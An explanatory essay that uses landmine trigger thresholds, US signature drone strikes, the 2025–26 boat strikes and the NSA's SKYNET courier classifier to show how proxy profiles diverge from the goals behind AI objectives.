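# Encoding a goal as a profile of observable features: what signature targeting shows about specifying AI objectives

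## What it means to replace a goal with a profile

A profile is a set of conditions on observable features that triggers an action, or earns a score, in place of a goal that nobody can observe directly. Profiles turn up wherever one party decides on behalf of another person or body, called the principal. For example, a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but its loan officers can't observe future repayment, so they look at income and existing debts. The bank is the principal, repayment is the goal, and income is a feature, meaning anything that someone can observe or measure about a case. A profile is one kind of proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal.

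The best-documented lethal use of profiles is the signature strike, in which the attacker targets people who match a profile without knowing who they are. AI developers face a similar problem, since they train and judge their systems by scores they can compute. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) identifies proxy metrics that fail to capture the intended goal as a basic source of misalignment, the gap between what an AI system does and what people want from it.

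The pressure-activated landmine has about as simple a profile as possible. *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper by Richard Moyes for Article 36, a British non-profit organisation that works for public scrutiny of weapons, uses it as a running example. The designer of an anti-personnel mine intends it for enemy soldiers, but nothing inside the mine can represent a soldier. It has a pressure plate and a spring, and when something heavier than about 10 kg presses on the plate, the spring compresses and the charge goes off. The entire profile is "heavier than 10 kg". An anti-vehicle mine works the same way with a bigger charge and a higher threshold, 150 kg in the paper's illustration. Both figures are indicative. In *Target profiles and labels* (2021), a podcast from the same organisation, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi give thresholds of 5 or 10 kg for anti-personnel mines and 30 to 50 kg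 or more for anti-vehicle mines.

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine by its purpose, as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". It doesn't specify how a designer turns "a person" into a trigger, so the trigger can be a tripwire or a pressure plate.

Article 36 calls the trigger condition a target profile, meaning the conditions under which a weapon applies force without any human first evaluating what set off the sensor. Other weapons already in use have profiles based on the heat shape of a vehicle, the sound of a ship or the radar signature of an incoming missile. Users of all these weapons choose a type of thing to strike, rather than a place and time as they would when firing an artillery shell. When someone lays a mine, for example, the place and time of the strike depend on what comes along.

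### Two sets that only partly overlap

Article 36 draws the problem as two overlapping circles. One holds the intended set, the cases the principal would want acted on if everything about them were known. The other holds the cases that match the profile. For the anti-personnel mine, the overlap contains enemy soldiers who step on the plate. The rest of the profile's circle contains farmers, children, cattle, trucks and the mine-layer's own troops. These are false positives, cases that match the profile but lie outside the intended set. A miss is a case in the intended set that does not match the profile, such as an enemy vehicle too light to set off an anti-vehicle mine.

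Profiles vary a great deal in how closely they match the intended targets. A weapon that responds to the acoustic signature of one particular warship may have almost no false positives. But a narrow profile will miss real targets whose sensor readings come out slightly wrong. A crude profile catches those targets, but also many things that aren't targets.

Invented numbers make the rates clearer. Suppose that over a season 1,000 animals, people and carts press on the plates along a mined track, and the army replaces each mine that explodes. Twenty of the thousand are enemy soldiers. All twenty weigh more than 10 kg, and so do 300 of the other 980, mostly villagers and livestock. Flagging a case means treating it as a match, which for a mine means exploding.

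| Term | Meaning | On the track |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the screened population that belongs to the intended set | 20 of 1,000, or 2% |
| False positive rate | Share of cases outside the intended set that the profile flags | 300 of 980, about 31% |
| Miss rate | Share of the intended set that the profile fails to flag | 0 of 20, or 0% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that belong to the intended set | 20 of 320, about 6% |

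The manufacturer could truthfully advertise a miss rate of zero, even though fifteen of every sixteen explosions would hit something other than a soldier. Raising the threshold to 150 kg would spare the villagers on foot, but it would also spare every soldier on foot, and the miss rate would go from 0 to 100%. No spring setting can separate the two groups, because weight does not distinguish them.

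The base rate depends on who and what uses the track, so the army can change it without altering the mines. If soldiers fence off the ground and keep villagers and livestock out, precision rises towards 100%. The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons allows armed forces to lay certain landmines only in marked, fenced and monitored areas. The advocacy group Article 36 similarly notes that the chance of a weapon that homes in on engine heat striking a military vehicle depends on how many civilian vehicles are in the area. A precision figure is therefore of little use without the place and date it applies to.

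### Why principals accept the gap

Despite errors like these, militaries have reasons to use profiles. Article 36 notes that a profile lets a commander strike things whose position the commander does not know, or things that have not yet arrived, and that it keeps working after everyone has left. A profile also allows a faster response, which is most obviously useful against an incoming missile. Article 36 also grants that a sensor can sometimes place force more exactly, or use less of it, than a person choosing coordinates.

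Profiles are also easier to check than goals. LaCroix borrows the principal-agent framework from economics, which studies what goes wrong when one party acts for another and the two know different things. The principal may be unable to see what the agent did, or to tell beforehand how able the agent is. A third problem is non-verifiability, where both parties can see what happened but neither could prove it to a court or a regulator. An observable feature helps with all three problems, but only for the aspects of the agent or its behavior that the feature captures.

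A policing example from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) shows the difference. Schauer compares an officer who must ticket drivers exceeding 55 miles per hour with one told to "ensure safe driving". A superior or a judge can later check the speed the first officer measured, but has only the second officer's opinion to review. Schauer himself focuses on how the speed limit restricts the officer, who may measure speed but may not decide what speed is unlawful or whom to excuse. For him, limiting the agent's discretion in this way is much of the reason for having rules at all.

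### Rules as generalisations

Schauer describes a rule as a generalisation that serves a purpose. For example, a rule that nobody under sixteen may drive might serve the purpose of letting only responsible people drive. The rule covers too much, because it bars a responsible fifteen-year-old, and too little, because it allows a reckless adult to drive. Similarly, "No dogs allowed" keeps a well-behaved guide dog out of a restaurant but doesn't exclude a bear. Schauer calls these faults over-inclusion and under-inclusion, and he regards them as normal in rules, not as evidence of bad drafting. They are the same errors as false positives and misses.

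A generalisation becomes a rule, in his sense, only when people follow it even in cases where it fits badly. A restaurant owner who admits a guide dog because it will annoy nobody is treating "no dogs" as a rule of thumb, to be set aside when it doesn't serve its purpose. An owner who turns the guide dog away because it is a dog has entrenched the generalisation. There is a continuum between the two, which includes decision-makers who weigh the value of having a rule alongside everything else. The landmine is at the entrenched end, because its spring mechanism allows no exceptions.

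Schauer (1988), in *Formalism*, concedes that entrenched rules "doom decisionmaking to mediocrity" by shutting out facts that might have led to the best result. But he argues that the alternative can be worse, because people who are free to set a rule aside when it looks wrong will sometimes misjudge when it is wrong. A single absurd result is therefore poor evidence against a rule. If following the rule produces six mistakes in a thousand decisions and free judgement produces ten, the principal should prefer the rule, even though each of the six will look foolish when it happens.

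Schauer calls the result the asymmetry of authority. It can be rational for an agent to do what seems best in a particular case, and equally rational for the designer of the arrangement to prevent it. He holds that whether the rule should prevail depends on the decision-makers and the setting, and he rejects any claim that rules are always good to have.

The argument applies to machines less easily than it might seem. It depends on comparing a rule with the judgement that the rule restrains, and a mine has no judgement to restrain. Article 36 calls target profiles a technical necessity, because without one a weapon of this kind could not get from sensing to exploding. The six-against-ten comparison therefore has to be between the mine and a sentry, or between the mine and leaving the track unguarded. Someone who defends a machine's profile on the ground that human discretion is unreliable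 still needs figures on how reliable the humans are.

Writing down a rule's purpose instead of a list of features helps less than one might expect, because a written purpose can fail in the same way as a written rule. Schauer's *Formalism* illustrates this with the rule "No vehicles in the park". Read literally, the rule excludes a statue of a truck, even though its purpose is peace and quiet and a statue makes no noise. Replacing the rule with "keep the park quiet" would allow the statue. But suppose a local athlete comes home with six Olympic gold medals, accompanied by a popular president who cannot walk, and the park is the only suitable place for the motorcade. Quiet was meant to please the residents, but enforcing it that day would disappoint them. The deeper purpose of pleasing residents could fail in the same way if it were written down, so a purpose can adapt to new cases only while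 it isn't fixed in words.

Adding exceptions creates a similar problem. Participants in the international debate on autonomous weapons have suggested that a weapon could hold its fire when it detects an ambulance. As Article 36 points out, "ambulance" then needs a profile too, which will have its own false positives and misses. Many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, and their markings are not always visible.

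### Commander's intent

Armed forces have long dealt with this problem among people, and their answer looks quite unlike a profile. A commander states the purpose of an operation along with the orders. *The Cmdr's Intent*, training material from the US Marine Corps University, defines intent as a clear and concise personal expression of that purpose, meant to guide subordinates' judgement when specific orders no longer apply. The Marine Corps Association's *The Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent* contrasts intent, which can change but does so less readily, with the mission, the tasks and the fire support plan, any of which can become obsolete after one major change in the situation.

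Commander's intent is still expressed in words, so Schauer's regress ought to apply to it. It remains workable because its readers supply what the words leave out. According to the Marine Corps University material, the length of the statement depends on how long the commander has worked with the subordinates and how much operational experience they have between them. A few lines are enough for officers who share most of the background, but strangers need a longer statement. Statements can also grow for worse reasons. In *Commander's Intent*, Dotterer, a US Army captain, complains that company commanders on exercise issued such lengthy guidance under that heading that the intent was hard to tell from the plan. A subordinate given a statement like that is again working from a list.

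Intent also gives up much of what made the profile appealing. No gauge can measure whether a lieutenant served the purpose of an operation, and everyone now relies on the lieutenant's discretion, which a rule would have narrowed. The US Army seems to accept these drawbacks openly. Its *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* lists competence, trust and risk acceptance among the principles that accompany commander's intent. A mine meets none of the conditions that make intent work. It is harder to say whether an AI system could meet them, and the answer probably varies by system.

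### Three ways of parting from the goal

A profile may fail to match its goal because it was wrong from the start, because the world changed, or because the profile itself changed. A wrongly struck vehicle looks the same in all three cases, but each cause takes different evidence to identify.

The landmine's profile was flawed from the start because weight does not distinguish soldiers from farmers. Anyone could have found this out by asking what else weighs more than 10 kg. Better sensors do not remove the problem. Minor and colleagues note that missile-defence systems have fired on civilian aircraft because the aircraft matched the profile. Narrow testing can hide such a fault. Article 36 imagines engineers who test an engine-heat profile only on armoured vehicles, then tell a commander that the weapon attacks armoured vehicles. The commander would be badly misinformed even though every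 test result was accurate. The fault is harder to find when software has learned the profile from data. In a policy note from later in 2019, Article 36 warns that commanders may then not know which characteristics trigger the weapon, and so cannot check for things that would trigger it by mistake.

A profile that fitted well can also stop fitting. Moyes, in the 2021 podcast, calls a target profile a "bundle of assumptions about the outside world", and those assumptions can become false. The fence around a minefield may fall down, or the soldiers guarding it may flee. An enemy who was a lawful target when the mine was laid may be wounded or surrendering by the time he steps on it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, asks commanders to foresee the relevant changes between switching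 a weapon on and the moment it strikes. It also describes how armed forces mostly avoid this difficulty at present, by using such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians. A warship remains a warship, but a building that is a military target only while fighters occupy it can lose that status within the hour without any change in its outline.

Rules for people go out of date in the same way. The US Constitution guarantees a jury in federal civil suits over more than twenty dollars, a sum worth far more in 1791 than it is now. The text has not changed, so rereading it will not reveal the problem, and someone has to compare the rule, or the profile, with the world again.

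Finally, the profile might change after the principal has approved it. Article 36 considers weapons that would build or refine their own profiles while operating, and the ICRC raises the same worry about machine learning that continues after an attack has begun. The commander would then have judged a profile that is no longer in use. Article 36 reasonably denies that a legal review can cover later changes by approving the weapon's capacity to change, because the review is supposed to examine what counts as a target. Replacing a profile between uses avoids this problem, provided that the commander understands the new profile and someone has approved it for that weapon.

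The new profile might even fit the goal better than the old one. Schauer gives the example of the US Constitution's minimum age of thirty for senators, which serves as a rough guarantee of maturity. Suppose Congress concluded, perhaps correctly, that thirty-five now serves that purpose better, and began to apply thirty-five instead. Schauer would object that Congress's job is to apply the rule and that it has no authority to revise it, however good the revision. Similarly, a profile changed without notice to the principal may produce fewer errors, but the principal did not choose the new errors and may not know what they are.

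## How signature strikes replaced identification with behaviour

The first US drone killings outside conventional battlefields were personality strikes, attacks on named individuals identified beforehand. In a signature strike, officials choose targets by behaviour or surroundings they associate with militants, without needing a name. Most of what outsiders know about this shift comes from anonymous officials, leaked papers and a few declassified documents. When the news organisation ProPublica pieced the history together in February 2013, the Obama administration still had not discussed signature strikes in public or answered several letters from members of Congress.

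### From a recognised voice to a suspicious convoy

The killing of Abu Ali al-Harithi in Yemen in November 2002 shows how the US identified its targets at first. Al-Harithi was a planner in the al-Qaeda cell that bombed the warship USS Cole, and the hunt for him had lasted a year. The political scientist Micah Zenko describes the strike in *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*. Drone footage showed al-Harithi's group leaving a compound in two cars, the men in one and the women in the other. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications for the US government, picked up a satellite phone call from the men's car. An analyst who had listened to tapes of al-Harithi for years recognised his voice, and the CIA fired a missile that killed him and five companions.

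The CIA wasn't sure who al-Harithi's companions were, and one turned out to be a US citizen. Zenko therefore counts the attack as the first signature strike. That stretches the term, since the CIA fired because of one man it had identified, but the label is reasonable for the other five. An unnamed official said that the CIA would not have fired if the women had not taken a separate car. So the passengers' sex, which observers could see from above, helped determine whether the CIA was willing to kill them along with al-Harithi.

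The US loosened its rule about identification in early 2008. That February the New York Times reported a new policy for Pakistan that the US and Pakistani governments had negotiated. Operators no longer had to confirm that a particular militant leader was present. They could attack convoys with the characteristics of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, if they judged the risk of civilian casualties to be low. The US was apparently still after leaders, but it now used a type of convoy as a proxy for them. The condition about civilians offered limited protection, because judging how many civilians are in a convoy takes some knowledge of who is in it. By the summer President Bush had relaxed the standard again, to what one of his officials called a "reasonable man" test: "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it."

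Barack Obama inherited the practice in 2009. According to the journalist Daniel Klaidman, whose account Zenko quotes, Obama authorised drone strikes before he learned that some of them were signature strikes, so he had approved a profile without knowing what it contained. The CIA's deputy director then explained that the agency could see many military-age men on the ground but didn't necessarily know who they were. Obama replied, "That's not good enough for me," but he let the practice continue.

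The number of strikes in Pakistan rose quickly. Airwars' *Pakistan*, a tally by a group that monitors civilian harm, lists 52 CIA drone strikes in 2009 after Obama's inauguration. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Pakistan* lists 128 in 2010, with 755 to 1,108 people reported killed. Unnamed officials told reporters that signature strikes had become the majority. Outsiders can't check this strike by strike, as ProPublica points out. The CIA may not have known that a commander later named among the dead was there, and a strike whose victims nobody can name may have been a failed attempt on a particular person.

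US and Pakistani accounts of an apparent signature strike in 2011 disagreed about who had been killed. US officials told the Associated Press that the strike killed about 20 militants. They said the group was heavily armed, some of its members had connections to al-Qaeda, and all had "acted in a manner consistent with" al-Qaeda-linked militants. Pakistani officials said the group was a meeting of tribesmen, and villagers gave the agency evidence that 38 civilians had died. Senator John McCain later reminded the administration that in many parts of Pakistan and Yemen virtually all men carry weapons, including civilians. There, a council of elders and a gathering of fighters may look much the same from the air. The strike set off a White House debate about whether such attacks were worth the diplomatic risk. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in International Business Times'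 *CIA-Led Drone Strikes to Continue After Obama Administration Review*, a review tightened the requirements but left the CIA with broad authority.

In April 2012 Obama approved signature strikes in Yemen too, by both the CIA and the military's Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC). Officials promised stricter conditions there. Their examples, collected by ProPublica, included clear signs of a plot against Americans and a truck fitted out to attack the US embassy in Sanaa. But some experts thought that particular strikes there had been aimed at local militants. The CIA had meanwhile renamed the practice "terrorist attack disruption strikes" because the old name had become an embarrassment.

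New rules in May 2013 required "near certainty" about the target and about civilians, and confined lethal action to people who posed a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. But the White House exempted the CIA's strikes in Pakistan. Zenko reports in *Obama's Drone Strikes Reforms Don't Apply to 46 Percent* that the agency could still target unknown people there, whether or not they posed an imminent threat.

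The rules still allowed signature strikes in the last year of Obama's presidency. The American Society of International Law summarises his July 2016 executive order on civilian casualties as a set of duties to train staff, take precautions, investigate incidents and acknowledge responsibility. A month later the administration released most of the 2013 guidance, after the American Civil Liberties Union had sued for it. The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its "Playbook" For Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) describes a procedure in the guidance for attacking "terrorist targets other than high-value terrorists". The guidance gives as examples vehicles carrying improvised bombs and buildings such as explosives stores. These are much better grounds for an attack than most of the signatures that officials had described to reporters.

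### How far each signature is from the law

Attacking strangers is not in itself unusual or unlawful in war. Jennifer Daskal, a law professor and former Justice Department attorney, told ProPublica that an attacker in a traditional conflict needs only reasonable grounds to think the target belongs to the enemy force. When regular armies fight, uniforms provide those grounds, and they make an excellent profile because soldiers wear them to be recognised. Al-Qaeda's members wear no uniform, so the CIA had to look for something else.

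The law of armed conflict allows attacks on two kinds of people outside regular armies: members of organised armed groups, and civilians who are directly participating in hostilities. The ICRC limits the first kind to people with a continuous combat function, meaning that fighting is their lasting role in the group. US officials use a looser test, based on whether someone takes and carries out orders within the group. For a civilian's act to count as direct participation, the ICRC says it must be likely to cause military harm or to injure protected people or property, must cause that harm directly, and must be designed to support one side against the other. A drone's camera can't show a person's role in an organisation or the purpose of an act, so operators have to infer both.

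The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2013), in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, found at least fourteen signatures in public accounts. He asked whether the behaviour, if it occurred, would make the person a lawful target, and whether the attacker had enough evidence that it occurred. He sorted the signatures into three groups by his answers to the first question.

| Signature | Legally adequate? | Reason |
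|---|---|---|
| Planning attacks | Always | This is direct participation |
| Transporting weapons, or handling explosives | Always | The weapons and explosives are military targets |
| An al-Qaeda compound or training camp | Always | The site is a military target |
| Armed men travelling towards the fighting | Sometimes | They must have a specific hostile purpose |
| Training to join al-Qaeda | Sometimes | Outside a camp, the trainee must be preparing for a specific operation or have fought before |
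| "Facilitating" terrorism | Sometimes | Guiding fighters qualifies, but recruiting or feeding them doesn't |
| A rest area | Sometimes | A barracks qualifies, but a home that occasionally lodges fighters doesn't |
| Military-age men in an area of known terrorist activity | Never | Age, sex and place show neither membership nor participation |
| Consorting with known militants | Never | Sympathisers and collaborators are not lawful targets |
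| Armed men in trucks in an al-Qaeda area | Never | Many civilians carry weapons |
| A "suspicious" compound in an al-Qaeda area | Never | Suspicion doesn't establish military use |

Heller also puts running a training camp in the middle group. The signatures at the top describe acts or objects that the law treats as targets, so the main risk is that the observer is mistaken about what they saw. Some of these signatures are still disputed. The ICRC's guidance treats moving weapons as only indirect participation unless it forms part of a specific operation, so a truck full of rifles may be a lawful target while its civilian driver is not. In a lecture on the article, reported by the UCLA International Institute (2013), Heller added that a compound used mainly for civilian purposes is a target only while fighters are using it for military ones.

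In the middle group, the missing fact is usually people's purpose. Two trucks of armed men may be driving the same road towards Afghanistan, one to join an attack and the other to go home. Telling them apart would take an informant or an intercepted call that revealed the plan.

The signatures at the bottom are about as closely connected to the legal category as weight is to being a soldier. Nearly all militants are men of fighting age, so the profile "military-age male" would miss few of them, but it would also include much of the civilian population. Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, gave the definition as "a male between the ages of 20 and 40" and added that one man's combatant is another man's "chump who went to a meeting". The category was in use before drones. Zenko quotes Colin Powell's memoir of Vietnam, where a helicopter pilot who saw a suspicious-looking man of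 military age would fire in front of him. If the man moved, the crew took this as evidence of hostile intent and fired at him.

Heller had to compile his list from remarks that officials made to journalists, because the CIA's actual criteria are secret. An official who mentioned "large groups of armed men" may have been giving one condition out of several. A combination of weak features can pick out far fewer people than any one of them, so a signature that looks hopeless by itself might have been reasonable as part of a longer profile. Officials did say that strikes followed days of surveillance and that the targets' "actions over time" had made the threat obvious, but nobody outside the government can test this without seeing the criteria.

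Heller is sceptical on the second question, about evidence. Confirming that someone belongs to an armed group takes prolonged tracking, intercepted calls and human sources. He doubts that the US would put so much effort into the low-ranking people whom signature strikes mostly killed, or that it had such sources in Pakistan's tribal areas. But US officials told Reuters, in *The drone affair* (2010), that Pakistani spies and informants were telling the CIA who the targets were. A Pakistani intelligence official in North Waziristan, however, told the same reporters, "They hit whoever they get." The quality of the evidence probably varied a good deal from strike to strike.

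### Did the strikes kill the people the US wanted?

The best argument for signature strikes is that they worked. Heller quotes a US official in Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* who said in 2011 that they had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes had. This is plausible because a man in hiding is hard to find by name but still has to travel with guards and visit camps. A former military official also told reporters that the CIA had killed most of the people on its list without knowing that they were there.

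Strikes on named people also had a poor record. By one account, the US needed as many as 16 strikes to kill Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, in 2009. The charity Reprieve has alleged that attempts to kill 41 named men killed some 1,147 people. Judging the profile fairly means comparing it with these results, much as Schauer compares a rule with the fallible discretion it replaces.

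Still, the official's claim is about a total, which depends on the number of strikes. Suppose the US carried out four signature strikes for every personality strike. If signature strikes killed twice as many wanted men in total, the average signature strike killed half as many as the average personality strike. The claim also leaves out how many other people died.

Reuters obtained figures on some 500 militants whom the US believed it had killed in Pakistan between 2008 and 2010. Only 8% of them, about 40 people, were top-tier targets or mid-to-high-level organisers. The agency's 2010 report expressed this as about twelve low-level fighters for every mid-to-high-level leader. Dawn relayed a Washington Post finding that, of at least 581 militants killed in 2010, only two were on a US list of most-wanted terrorists.

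The 8% figure and the official's claim can both be true. If about 40 leaders died in all, signature strikes might have killed 27 of them and personality strikes 13, along with hundreds of people of lower rank. The 8% covers both kinds of strike, so it doesn't measure the precision of signature strikes alone. It also depends on the US estimate of the dead. The Express Tribune's *Drone strikes killed 500 militants* reports that Reuters' own count was nearly 850 people in at least 110 strikes, which would make the 40 leaders less than 5% of the dead. The label "militant" is also doubtful, because officials in effect counted every military-age man in a strike zone as a combatant.

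Whether 8% is a bad result depends on whom the US meant to kill. In public, officials described a campaign against senior al-Qaeda leaders. By that standard, more than nine in ten of the militants killed were not intended targets. But Reuters reported that a secret directive had widened the CIA's "target set", and officials argued that people of apparently low rank could be essential to an organisation. If the goal was to kill fighters of any rank, most of the 500 may have been intended targets, provided they were fighters at all. The government never settled in public which goal applied, so nobody can work out how often the profile was wrong.

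Killing wanted men is only a proxy for the strikes' stated goal. John Brennan, then Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said the purpose of any such action was to prevent attacks and save lives, which none of these figures measures. *Analyzing the Legality and Effectiveness of US Targeted Killing* (2023) observes that the legal debate over targeted killing has hardly addressed whether it is effective.

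### The boat strikes of 2025 and 2026

On 2 September 2025 the US military began attacking boats that it suspected of smuggling drugs in the Caribbean, and later in the eastern Pacific. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the first attack as head of JSOC, told senators that the campaign draws on 25 years of experience in targeting people. By September 2026 at least 231 people had died in 69 strikes (CBS News, *4 killed in U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean*, 2026). Another strike killed four people in October (CBS News, *Another U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat kills 4, SOUTHCOM says*, 2026), and six more died on 30 November (Ceder, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*, 2026), bringing the reported toll to at least 241.

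The Trump administration argues that the United States is in an armed conflict with "designated terrorist organizations", a secret list that may include dozens of groups. It also invokes the president's powers as commander in chief and the right of self-defence. A classified Justice Department opinion reportedly treats the drugs as lawful military targets because the cartels earn revenue from selling them. Many experts on the laws of war, and members of Congress from both parties, say that no such armed conflict exists and that the people on the boats are civilians, whom the military may not kill unless they pose an imminent threat of violence.

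If there is no armed conflict, human rights law applies, and Heller concluded that it would forbid most of the signature strikes that the law of war permits. Even if there is one, raising money for an armed group is what Heller calls a war-sustaining activity, which doesn't make a person a lawful target. The administration avoids this problem by arguing that the strikes target the cargo rather than the crew. But Senator Tim Kaine, who sits on the Armed Services Committee, has said that the presence of narcotics is not one of the criteria for choosing a boat. If he is right, the profile omits the fact that the administration's legal argument depends on.

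In October 2025 Pentagon officials briefed members of the House Armed Services Committee, including Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat. In *Trump Administration Admits It Doesn’t Know Who Exactly It’s Killing*, Jacobs told The Intercept that the officials said the military did "not need to positively identify individuals on the vessels" it attacked, and only had to show a connection to a listed organisation or an affiliate. By her account, they also said that the government could not hold or try the survivors of one attack because it lacked the evidence.

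The Pentagon's press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, said publicly that December, "Our intelligence absolutely confirms who these people are." But seven government officials told The Intercept that the military had admitted the opposite in classified briefings (*Pentagon Claims It “Absolutely” Knows Who It Killed in Boat Strikes*). The two positions are easier to reconcile if "who these people are" means that they match the profile, which could be true of someone whose name nobody knows.

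Coast Guard records give a rough idea of how often suspicions about boats are correct. Between September 2024 and early October 2025, the Coast Guard stopped 212 boats suspected of carrying drugs towards the United States, and 41 of them, about 19%, had no contraband. The military may choose its targets more carefully, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio has said that the military has called off strikes when a boat didn't meet the criteria or there was doubt. If the military were wrong as often as the Coast Guard, about 13 of its first 69 strikes would have hit boats with nothing illegal aboard. Even if the military were right about a boat's cargo, it still wouldn't know what each person aboard was doing there.

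The first boat had eleven people aboard. It otherwise looked like a smuggler's boat, a fast 40-foot craft with four engines that had left a Venezuelan smuggling town at night. But such boats usually have a crew of two or three, since each extra person takes up space and fuel and adds a security risk. Only four of the more than 60 later strikes involved boats with six or more people aboard. William Baumgartner, a retired rear admiral who once ran Coast Guard drug interdiction in the region, called the presence of eleven people an obvious red flag. Bradley ordered the attack anyway. Two men survived the first missile and clung to the wreckage for about 45 minutes, until Bradley ordered another that killed them.

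The passengers may have been paying to travel, or they may have been trafficked. When asked at a classified briefing whether trafficking victims could have been among the dead, Rear Admiral Brian Bennett of the Joint Staff answered, "They could be," according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims of Human Trafficking*. Acquaintances told the Associated Press that one of the dead, Luis Martínez, had made his living smuggling both drugs and people. The presence of women in al-Harithi's car would reportedly have stopped the 2002 attack, but eight or nine unexplained passengers did not stop the one in 2025.

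The Pentagon later told officials in classified briefings that one person on the boat had belonged to a designated organisation and that the other ten were affiliates. Two of those officials found the explanation vague and got the impression that little more than a conversation with a member might make someone an affiliate. If so, a trafficking victim who had spoken to the smuggler about the crossing would count as an affiliate.

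## How a profile is learned from a few known cases

Officials devised the signatures for Pakistan, Yemen and the Caribbean themselves, from what they believed militants and smugglers do. Analysts can also use software to find a signature, without deciding beforehand that a convoy or a boat with four engines is suspicious. They collect cases they are sure about and measure many features of each, and the software finds which combinations set those cases apart from everyone else.

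The most detailed public example is *SKYNET* (2012), a set of US National Security Agency slides describing a search for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistani phone records. Edward Snowden leaked the slides, and The Intercept (2015) published them. Couriers could lead analysts to the people they carried messages for. In 2011, the CIA found Osama bin Laden partly by tracking a courier through phone calling patterns.

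### Seven phones and 55 million others

The analysts started with seven phones that someone else in the agency had told them belonged to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leadership. Each of the seven was strictly a pair of a phone number and a SIM card's identity number, so one person could account for more than one. The analysts wanted to find other people who "behave similarly". The search covered all phones seen in Pakistan that had never left Pakistan or Afghanistan, about 55 million.

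The records were metadata, which show when and where people used their phones and which numbers they were in touch with, but not what they said. The analysts computed 80 features for each phone from these records. Some features described travel, such as the number of different cell towers a phone had connected to, which was higher for the couriers than for typical Pakistanis. Others described calling habits, such as the average daily volume of incoming calls. The analysts chose not to use call chaining, the older technique of starting from a suspect's phone and following its calls to other people. A phone could therefore score highly even if it had never been in contact with a courier.

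SKYNET also used hand-written criteria. According to The Intercept, another 2012 presentation on the programme listed questions such as who had travelled from Peshawar to Lahore or Faisalabad and back in the past month. It also listed behaviours such as swapping SIM cards too often, receiving calls but never making any, and visiting airports. These are the same type of signature as "armed men in trucks". In the machine-learning version, the software had to find a more selective combination among the 80 features.

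### Averages and decision trees

The analysts first tried a centroid detector. They averaged each feature over the known couriers to get the centroid, the feature values of an imaginary typical courier. They then scored every other phone by how close its values were to the centroid.

The method is simple, but it doesn't use data from other people's phones, so closeness counts on every feature, including those on which couriers are no different from anyone else. Averaging might also produce a profile that fits no courier. If some couriers make short trips every day and others make one long trip a month, the centroid falls between the two groups. This could have happened here, since one chart sorts the courier phones into "remote" and "local" communications.

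The second detector was a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. For example, the first question might be whether a phone has connected to more than forty towers and, if it has, the next might be whether it makes fewer than two calls a day. The software picks the questions that best separate the couriers' phones from the others in its training data. It builds each tree from a different random sample of the phones and features, so that the trees make different mistakes. A phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's.

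A forest needs examples of both kinds, and the analysts had no list of people they knew to be innocent. They drew 100,000 phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a target. This assumption was fairly reasonable. Even if Pakistan had 1,000 couriers with a phone each, a random 100,000 out of 55 million phones would include only about two of them. If those two scored highly, the analysts would count them as false positives, which would make the detector look slightly worse than it was.

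### Leaving out one courier at a time

Testing a detector on the couriers it was trained on proves very little, because it may have learned quirks of those particular phones. The analysts therefore trained the detector on six of the seven couriers and compared the seventh's score with those of the random phones. They repeated this until each courier had been left out once.

A detector flags every phone that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more couriers but also flags more people who aren't couriers. To compare detectors, the analysts set each one's threshold so that it missed half of the couriers, then reported its false positive rate. A detector that scored phones at random would flag half of the innocent phones at that threshold.

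| Detector | False positive rate at a 50% miss rate | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 50% | 1/23,000 |
| Centroid, all features | 20% | 1/18,000 |
| Centroid, outgoing features only | 43% | 1/27,000 |
| Random forest, seven couriers | 0.18% | 1/9.9 |
| Random forest, seven couriers plus phones from reports | 0.008% | 1/14 |

The centroid was close to useless. In early experiments, the analysts had found thresholds at which the false positive rate and the miss rate were both between 10% and 20%. But performance became "much worse" when they compared the couriers only with phones that had been seen in Pakistan, had not been seen outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, and did not belong to the US or its close intelligence allies. Presumably the earlier comparison had included many phones that nobody would confuse with a courier's. A false positive rate depends on which innocent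 people are in the test, just as the landmine's false positive rate depended on who used the track.

The forest did far better. At a rate of 0.18%, about 180 of 100,000 random phones would score above the threshold, although one slide includes the condition "if we're allowed to miss half of them".

The analysts then looked for more examples by searching one NSA office's intelligence reports for the word "courier" and collecting the phone numbers in them. They kept only the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. With these phones added to the training data, the false positive rate fell to 0.008%, or about 8 phones in 100,000.

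These additions were weaker evidence than the original seven. A detector learns from labels, which are the recorded verdicts on cases. Here the verdict was that a phone number had appeared in a report containing a particular word, so a courier's cousin could have been added this way. The travel filter may have removed some of these people, but it also built the analysts' assumptions about how couriers travel into the examples from which the forest was supposed to discover those patterns.

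The mean reciprocal rank in the table got slightly worse when the analysts added the extra phones. To compute it, they ranked each held-out courier among the test phones, divided one by the rank, and averaged the results. A courier in first place contributes 1 and a courier in hundredth place only 0.01, so the measure mostly reflects the couriers at the top. The false positive rate at a 50% miss rate depends on the courier in the middle. The extra phones therefore seem to have helped with couriers ranked near the middle and hurt a little with the best-ranked ones.

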